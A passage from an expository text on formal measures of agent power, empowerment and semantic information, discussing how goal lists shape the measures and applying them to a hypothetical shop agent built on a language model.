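Individual power also reflects the cost of having too many options. Adding an option can never reduce empowerment, but it can lead to more mistakes. For a near-rational person whose options each attain a different goal, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about

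(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, there are 19 options. Language-model agents can have the same difficulty, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in Babu and Iyer's tests.

Individual power isn't a lower bound on empowerment. In the simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, it averaged 1.23 bits, about twice the average empowerment. Only the floor calculated from individual power belongs in their chain. If ζ is 1, every outcome is a goal, and the agent always picks the best action, then one-step individual power is the same as the success-weighted count of outcomes described earlier for tool calls. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under these conditions, one-step individual power is at least as large as empowerment.

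The measure's weakness is that somebody has to choose the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this choice can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation, for example by dividing some goals more finely than others. Suppose the shop adds ten goals, one for attaching a gift message to each order. A fully reliable agent's power rises from 3.46 to 4.39 bits, although its abilities haven't changed. If every possible note counts as a separate goal, the value returns to 335 bits.

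Their remedy is to take the goals from the AI system's model of the world by making every state in it a goal. For a fully reliable agent in a deterministic world, one-step power without discounting then equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which is empowerment. The analyst therefore has to choose states again instead of goals.

A list of goals at least makes the purpose of the measurement explicit. Scoring the agent on customers' usual requests would measure how useful it is to the shop, and scoring it on thefts and accidents would measure how much damage it could do if someone asked it to. The same agent could score high on one list and low on the other.

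### Information that matters for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival instead of an outside list of goals to decide which information matters. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. They identify it by scrambling the connection between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system survives less well. A bird that remembers where it has hidden food is more likely to die if someone moves it to a random place. Moving a rock to a different field doesn't change how long it lasts. The amount of semantic information is the least information that can be preserved without reducing survival.

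This measures what a system knows about its environment rather than what it can change, so it can't replace empowerment. To apply it to a language-model agent, the analyst would also have to choose what must survive (the model's weights, one session or a memory file) and for how long. Stored weights are like the rock, because a file on a disk lasts equally long whether or not the model knows anything about the shop. The agent would be more like the bird if the shop's owner replaced it after too many wrong cancellations, since scrambling its knowledge of the orders would then shorten its service. But its survival would then depend on what the owner wanted, so the analyst would again need to know somebody's goals.
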